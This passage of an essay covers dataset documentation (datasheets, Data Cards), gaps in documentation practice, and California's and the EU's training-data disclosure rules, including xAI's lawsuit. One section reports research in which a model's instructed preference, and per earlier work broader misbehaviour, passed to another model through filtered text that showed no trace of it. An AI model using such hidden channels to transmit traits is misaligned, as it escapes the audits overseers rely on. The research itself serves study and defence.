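The comparison with electronic components has a weak point, because there is no standard test for how far a corpus departs from the world. By contrast, almost 20,000 experts help set international standards for electronic components, including standard tests, and a buyer can check a capacitor with a meter. Gebru and colleagues themselves warn that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

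### What the questions cover

A datasheet consists of answers to more than fifty questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Dataset creators should read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues advise against automating the answers, because the questions are supposed to make creators think. They also tested the questions with product teams at two US companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them through the other groups.

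Several questions in the 2021 version of *Datasheets for Datasets* could expose a selection effect. Those on composition include "If the dataset is a sample, then what is the larger set?" and "Is the sample representative of the larger set". Creators whose sample is not representative should explain why, for example because some items were "withheld or unavailable". The collection questions include "what was the sampling strategy", and the preprocessing questions cover whether items were removed and whether the creators saved the raw data. Full answers for C4 would name Common Crawl as the larger set, describe the blocklist and link to the pages it removed. A reader could then compare the corpus with and without the blocklist, as Deas and colleagues did for African American Language.

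"Datasheets for Datasets" includes the question "Is any information missing from individual instances?" An instance is one item in the dataset, such as a web page or a photograph. The question therefore covers only gaps within items, such as a photograph's missing date, and not photographs that are absent because nobody took them.

Two other formats overlap with datasheets. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for language data. These include the language variety and the speakers' demographics, which would help a reader notice that a dialect is missing, but people who crawl the web seldom know who wrote a page. Data Cards, developed at Google by Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), are structured summaries of 31 themes, with an emphasis on context that a reader could not infer from the data. Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams on 22 cards and found that teams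 often copied the finished card of a similar dataset, which spread errors, and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. A reader looking for a selection effect then can't tell whether a question does not apply or the team did not know the answer.

### How people answer them

Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the full list of datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with. Of the 11 datasheets the researchers analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. Its author spent five or six hours on it, while others took between 30 minutes and three hours. When asked to describe how they would support older versions of the dataset, many participants wrote only "Yes".

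The answers were often weakest on the points that matter for selection effects. Participants who used data gathered by others often could not say how or when it was collected. Two who worked with web-scraped text said they trusted the team that supplied it to have done things properly. Participants who didn't know an answer often left it blank or said so, and only one asked a colleague for help. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant explained.

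Heger and colleagues say their study does not evaluate datasheets. They left out the guidance on when to answer each question, and most of the datasets were for internal use. Participants saw benefits in documentation, and some said the questions had made them think. Even so, a company that simply hands its staff the form should expect thin answers.

Public datasets show a similar pattern. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) read the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. The table gives the share of pages with some information on each point.

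| Information on the download page | Share of datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95 |
| Description of the items | 92 |
| How the creators acquired the items | 53 |
| Missing values | 50 |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39 |
| Period of collection | 19 |
| Uses to avoid | 2 |

These figures count any mention, however brief, and a research paper about the dataset may contain more information. The figure for missing values averages over large differences between repositories. Information about missing values appeared for all the datasets in one repository, 88% in another, 12% in a third and none in the fourth. Rondina and colleagues attribute differences like this to the fields that each repository builds into its pages, so a repository can improve documentation considerably by adding a field to a form.

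Hugging Face, which scored zero on missing values, gives its users a template for dataset cards. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that in March 2023 only 30.9% of Hugging Face's 24,065 datasets had a card with any text, though these accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all the recommended sections, but the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 17% of cards at least partly covered how the dataset was created, and 9% at least partly covered considerations for its use.

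Web corpora are likely to be less well documented than datasets whose makers deal directly with people. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices and found that crowdsourced and directly collected datasets were more likely than scraped ones to document ethical matters such as consent. They note that a mention of consent does not establish that the consent was adequate.

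Documentation of language models' pretraining data also has large gaps, and newer documentation is not reliably better. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documents for 41 open models, or groups of related models, against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. The documents for 37 met the criterion for the amount of data, but only three met the criterion for the mix of subject areas and two for the mix of languages. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. For instance, Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its text sources and the proportion of each, but the company's later reports had no equivalent breakdown. The criteria are strict, and partial information often earned no credit. Still, a model's documentation usually does not show how much Javanese, for example, was in its training data.

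A fully completed datasheet doesn't guarantee reliable data either. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) objects that datasheets provide no systematic way to judge a dataset's quality. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, a dataset covering four countries. Its data statement for the whole collection is exemplary, but annotator agreement on the Kenyan part was only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reader who relied on the general statement would not know to distrust that part.

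There is also little evidence that documentation tools achieve what their designers hope. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres et al., 2026) reviewed 59 publications, 51 of which proposed a tool or framework. The original proposals for tools meant to encourage reflection did not show that creators reflected more or that their datasets improved. Other researchers later provided some evidence for the more widely adopted tools, so this is more a lack of testing than a finding that the tools fail. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving the tool's users or other stakeholders.

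Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues also argue that the tools leave too much to individuals. For example, the person filling in a datasheet may have no access to records of what a contractor paid crowdworkers. About half of the 51 tools now automate some or all of the work, which saves time but also removes some of the thinking that Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to do.

### Documentation debt

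In software, "technical debt" is the extra work that comes later from putting speed before quality. Emily Bender and colleagues coined "documentation debt" for the equivalent in training data, where developers collect a dataset without documenting it and it is then too large to document afterwards. In *Tackling Documentation Debt* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues extend the term to a whole research field. They say a field can be in debt because nobody wrote the information down, or because the information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it.

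German Credit is a set of loan records from the 1970s that researchers use to test whether algorithms treat men and women equally. One variable combines sex and marital status, and one of its values covers both women who are or have been married and single men. Nobody can recover the sex of those applicants, although the original documentation implied otherwise. Researchers were still publishing comparisons of men and women years after a corrected version of the documentation appeared. The records also include only applicants who received a loan, a selection effect that a good datasheet would state at the top.

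German Credit is small enough for one person to check. Common Crawl contains text from over a billion pages, which would take about 1,900 years to read at one page a minute. But size is only part of the problem, because a random sample is enough to estimate how common something is. For example, a random sample of 10,000 Chinese documents from CulturaX would contain about 164 that match state-coordinated articles, enough to estimate their share to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

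Sampling works less well for rare text. African American Language appears in one document in 110,000 in FineWeb-Edu, so the same sample would probably contain none. Readers also have to recognise what they are looking for, and a scripted article may look like any other news story. Some information, such as which pages a filter discarded, cannot be recovered from the corpus if the developers did not record it.

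### Why description does not correct the data

Even a developer who documents everything on time may do nothing about source distortion. The argument has three steps:

1. A datasheet contains only what its author knows or can find out.
2. An author who sees only the collected items cannot count what nobody wrote. In the invented sheep example, the author could correctly report how often the corpus mentions each colour, but not the mention rates needed to recover the true share of black sheep.
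3. A described distortion still trains the model. The training objective depends on the text of the corpus and not on its datasheet. If two developers train the same model on the same corpus in the same way, the one with a perfect datasheet gets the same result as the one with none, unless she acts on it.

The second step has a limit, because an author can bring in evidence from outside the corpus, as CoDa did. But that is new research and goes well beyond filling in a form.

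The table describes an invented corpus of Chinese web pages that includes news articles scripted by the government and not labelled as such. The middle column shows how the corpus's creators might honestly answer six of the datasheet questions, in shortened form. The last column shows how the answers might change after a search for known scripts. The percentages are those that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX.

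| Question | Creators' answer | Answer after a search for scripts |
|---|---|---|
| What are the items? | Chinese web pages | Chinese web pages, some containing text from government scripts |
| What is the larger set? | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Is the sample representative? | Not checked, and the filters favour longer pages | Not checked, but 1.64% of documents match state-coordinated articles, and up to 24% on some political topics |
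| Is information missing from items? | No, each has its full text and web address | Yes, scripted articles do not name the government as their author |
| Are there redundancies? | We removed exact duplicates | Passages from the same script remain on many sites |
| Are there uses to avoid? | None known | Answering questions about Chinese politics without further checks |

The answers in the middle column are true and more detailed than many of those Heger and colleagues received. The web addresses would have identified few of the scripts, because most of those in CulturaX appeared outside known government and news sites. Filling in the last column requires a collection of known scripts and a reason to look for them.

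The improved answers still leave out criticism that censors deleted or that people were afraid to write. The corpus itself changes only if the developer removes the matching documents.

### The case for datasheets

Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to help people make better decisions about data, which can change what a model learns. They did not claim that a datasheet would correct a dataset. A developer who reads the last row of the table can choose a different corpus for a chatbot that will answer political questions. One team in Heger's study had started writing its own short datasheets after finding a dataset useless because nobody had recorded where it came from. However, the participants mostly wanted to know whether they had permission to use a dataset, and thought less about whether they should.

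Documentation can have more effect during collection. Pushkarna and colleagues describe a Google team assembling biographies from Wikipedia to test translation systems on people from many parts of the world. Writing a Data Card took about 20 hours and led the team to reconsider how it selected the biographies and defined gender. The project took longer, but the team designed the dataset more deliberately. This is one case, reported by the designers of Data Cards, but it is the kind of effect that Gebru and colleagues hoped for. It also partly answers the second step of the objection, since the documentation questions may prompt creators to ask for what writers would otherwise leave out, as in the caption experiment.

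Developers can use a record of what a filter removed to correct for its effects. The C4 blocklist kept about 63% of the documents labelled as African American Language, compared with 92% of documents overall. A developer who knew these rates could give the remaining African American Language documents about one and a half times their normal weight in training. This would restore their share but not the removed documents themselves, and it would repeat the dialect classifier's labelling errors.

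Independent audits are the best argument for openness about data. C4 was open, so outsiders could discover what its blocklist did. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes two cases in which outside researchers found offensive labels and pornographic images in image datasets, which led to the removal of a large part of ImageNet and all of TinyImages. Withdrawing a dataset does not delete the copies people have already made, but new users can no longer download it from its makers.

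These audits depended mainly on having the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation from access, which can mean seeing the whole dataset, seeing part of it, or being told whether it contains a given document. The paper points out that outsiders can hardly check a dataset's description by questioning the finished model. For example, the model's answers won't reveal whether writers consented.

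A good description of a dataset can sometimes substitute for access to it. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's published account alone. But a rebuilt dataset may differ from the original in ways that matter. Paullada and colleagues cite a team that closely followed the documented procedure for ImageNet and still obtained a dataset with different statistical properties. The main reason was the threshold for how many annotators had to agree on a label, which could easily seem too minor to record.

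### A preference that readers cannot find in the text

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a case that contradicts the assumption behind audits that someone who examines the data closely enough will find whatever might affect the model. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at dolphins. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it about its favourite animal.

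The copy named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a GPT-4.1 nano that had received no such instruction. The effect was nearly as large, at 18.1 points, when the copy was trained on faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins, such as a statement calling them "vicious bullies". Paraphrases of the same insults by the uninstructed model caused no significant change, so training on text about dolphins does not by itself explain the result. In a further check, another model found that seven of the accepted paraphrases it examined, about 0.3%, had softened or reversed an insult.

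The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, dolphins and eagles; it was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, so they may still differ subtly in meaning. The model that wrote the text and the model trained on it were copies of each other, and earlier evidence on whether preferences pass between different models is mixed. A preference for dolphins is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that broader misbehaviour could pass from one model to another through sequences of numbers.

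For text written by models, a record of its origin may be more useful than any amount of reading. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where text came from and testing the model that wrote it. The record would have to be detailed, because GPT-4.1 nano wrote both sets of paraphrases, and the only difference was that it was instructed to love dolphins when writing one of them. A datasheet that named the model but left out its instructions would have been identical for both.

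## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Datasheets are voluntary, but California and the European Union now require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Neither law requires developers to state whether the data are representative or what the data omit.

### California's twelve items

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use, or substantially modifies one, to post "a high-level summary" of its training data on their website. The requirement has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. The law exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft, or by federal agencies for defence. It has no general exemption for small companies or openly released models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their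 training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

The summary must cover twelve items. The table pairs them with the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all of the company's public systems in a few short paragraphs.

| Required item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the data | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers (no names) |
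| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Not stated directly, though some comes from partners |
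| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

Only the item on cleaning concerns filters. A developer must state whether it cleaned the data and why, but not what it removed. OpenAI's answer is consistent with a classifier like GPT-3's, a language identifier that drops many pages from East Asia, or a program that only deletes duplicates. These differ greatly in whose writing they keep.

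Three of the answers rely on the word "may". Shen and colleagues describe how food companies responded similarly to US labelling rules on the allergen sesame. The companies began to list it more often because they were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little. A developer that says its data may contain personal information also takes little risk and tells readers almost nothing.

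Other companies' statements are not much more specific. According to Shen and colleagues, Google published one brief statement covering services from advertising to Gemini, while Anthropic gave the most detail, including some about how it acquires and processes data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's headings, but under "Sources and Owners" it lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

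The law's wording allows this. An earlier version of the bill required "a description" of the data. Shen and colleagues report that a committee changed this to a high-level summary after objections about trade secrets and technical feasibility, and that the Senate version let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. Bias was one of the reasons for the bill, but it does not appear in any of the twelve items. The judiciary committee thought transparency could help reduce bias, and the California Labor Federation wanted workers to know about biases in systems that might assess them.

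The law also sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under the same law only if the missing disclosure cost them money, and they can't claim penalties. But full disclosure about copyrighted material could help someone sue the developer for far more. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might therefore rationally choose not to comply.

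### The European template

The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must use.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duty applies to open-source models too. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

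The template is more specific than the Californian list and covers post-training as well as pretraining. The table shows the fields most relevant to distortion, with the answers from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Field in the template | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text, in one of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens, the top range |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of official EU languages |
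| Other characteristics, such as regional or demographic ones, where practicable | The corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage" |
| Names of large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| How the provider selected parts of those datasets | Not stated for Common Crawl |
| The top 10% of crawled domain names, by amount of content | Categories such as "region-specific portals" (no names) |
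| Models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
| Other sources, including human labels and feedback | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors, for example with experienced professionals |
| Measures to remove illegal content | These "may include" keyword rules and classifiers |

The answer doesn't show whether the corpus contains a billion words of Maltese, an official EU language, or a thousand. That may well be acceptable, because the template does not require proportions. However, the template explicitly requires a list of domain names, which is missing.

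Two of the fields come close to addressing selection effects. In one, providers should describe regional or demographic characteristics of the data, but only where the information is readily available and relevant. In the other, they should give their "general approach to selecting" parts of a large public dataset. OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it filtered its data "for quality and safety", but does not define quality.

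The template's section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but explicitly leaves out "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". Most quality filters fit that description. The template includes human ratings under other sources, but providers don't have to say who the raters were or what instructions they received. Without this information, a reader can't judge whether the ratings were likely to reward agreement with the user.

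The summaries also reveal little about changes between models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) matches the one for GPT-6 Astra almost word for word. Apart from the models' names, the main differences are the dates and the models that produced synthetic data. The crawled data go back to about 2018 in one document and to March 2013 in the other, with no explanation.

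### Are providers complying?

Large providers were slow to publish summaries. The advocacy group Open Future found in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models after the duty began, but had published only short descriptions of the data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries and found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

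Most providers published a summary as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August. The lab grades each summary using a method of 242 checks developed by Blankvoort and Pandit, who work there. The summaries averaged about a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, and most of those that named Common Crawl did not say which version they had used. Without the version, an outsider can't look up which pages the provider started from. The grades and the count of missing summaries reflect the lab's reading of the law, and the AI Office may read it differently.

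Even a complete summary is hard to compare or check. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, falls in the same size range for training text as the largest commercial models. Providers also state which kinds of sources they used but not how much of each, and nobody outside the company confirms the answers. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but its first formal requests for information, sent to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 August 2026, were apparently about security practices (Mondaq, 2026).

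Food labels suggest how inaccurate unchecked disclosures can be. Shen and colleagues note that US regulators sampled food products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Disclosures about training data are harder to verify than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because nobody can work out from a finished model what share of its corpus was in Maltese, for example.

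In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers score developers on how much they disclose. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the December 2025 edition placed training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, especially how developers acquire it and what characteristics it has. That edition appeared before California's law took effect and before the EU could fine anyone, so it isn't evidence about whether the laws work. Shen and colleagues write that the index does not make clear what each of its data indicators is supposed to achieve, such as better protection of privacy or copyright.

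### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Californian law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment, because forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, and the First Amendment, because the law compels it to speak. The company also calls the law too vague to follow.

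California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the government can require more easily than other speech. Its lawyers say xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. They also argue that the information helps people compare systems and assess where biases might come from.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The constitutional questions remain open. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty still applies. xAI has posted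 a summary, which lists only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

California's arguments are hard to reconcile. If the law requires only a summary like the one OpenAI has posted, companies would have to reveal few secrets, but nobody could use the summary to trace a bias. Requiring enough detail to trace one would strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. The Institute for Law & AI expects that the appeal may shape how courts evaluate other AI transparency requirements.

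### Lists, reasons and secrets

Will Orr argues that more detailed lists of contents would not solve the problem, because they don't explain why the material was included. Outsiders also don't know how the companies' crawlers find new pages or prioritise them for copying. Orr cites research suggesting that these methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. He also objects that documentation written afterwards makes a series of improvised choices look like a tidy procedure, so readers can't see that the developers could have chosen differently.

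This is a fair criticism of both laws. California requires developers to state the purpose of cleaning, but "performance and accuracy" is hardly an explanation. Better explanations would not be enough, though. The purpose of the C4 blocklist is fairly obvious from the words on it, but knowing it would not have revealed that the list disproportionately removed African American Language. People can use stated reasons to argue about whether a choice was justified, but they need data to find its effects.

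Developers have a serious case for keeping some information about their training data secret. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports xAI's argument that companies spend significant time and money finding good data. In its appeal, xAI added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. Open Future disagrees because it thinks all the major developers start from essentially the same public data, so their lists of domains would be nearly identical.

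Nobody can check that prediction until several providers publish their lists. If it is right, the valuable secrets are probably in how companies filter and mix the data. The European Commission's notice protects this kind of secret, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Anyone who wants to study selection effects needs this information, so trade secrecy does conflict with disclosure, even if xAI exaggerates the conflict.

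It would also be unfair to judge the laws only by what they reveal about bias. Four of California's twelve items concern intellectual property, licensing or personal data. The EU notice lists copyright as the first purpose of the summaries and data protection as the second. It then says that they may help companies that build on a model to "assess the diversity of the data" and prevent discrimination. Article 10 of the AI Act deals with representativeness more directly. It requires "sufficiently representative" data for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care or criminal justice, but does not oblige anyone to publish a description of the data.

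The summaries also serve their main purposes poorly. Neither law gives an author a way to look up whether a model was trained on her book. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about whether they used particular websites, but providers aren't required to.

### What fuller disclosure could reveal

Shen and colleagues conclude that checking how well training data represent a population takes a large random sample or access to all the data. To study a filter, a sample of the finished corpus is not enough, because it contains none of the pages that the filter removed. An auditor would need one random sample from before filtering and another from after. The rate at which the filter keeps a group's pages, divided by the rate at which it keeps pages overall, equals

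(the group's share after filtering) / (the group's share before filtering).

If pages in Nigerian English make up 2% of a crawl but 1% of the filtered corpus, the filter kept them at half the average rate. The auditor can calculate this without seeing the filter's code or the whole corpus. A developer could also publish the ratio itself, which would give competitors little help in copying the filter. Somebody would still have to choose the groups and recognise their writing, which can be difficult, as the dialect classifier's errors show.

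Publishing the filter's code would allow more searching tests. Outsiders could run it on pages of their own choosing and find effects that the developer never thought to measure, as researchers did with ten filters in *AboutMe*. Some other distortions require different records:

- To look for unlabelled state media, an auditor could compare the corpus with known government scripts, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
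- To find out whether raters rewarded agreement, the auditor would need a sample of the preference data and the raters' instructions.
- For synthetic text, the auditor would need the prompts as well as the name of the model, as the dolphin experiment showed.

Disclosures about training data would not settle whether the finished model is biased. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give extra weight to under-represented views during training, so a representative corpus is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

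Even full access covers only what people wrote and someone collected. With complete records of crawling and filtering, an auditor could restore the pages that a filter removed, but would still find more mentions of black sheep than of white ones. The developer also cannot disclose the civil servant's objection to the headscarf rule if she never wrote it down.
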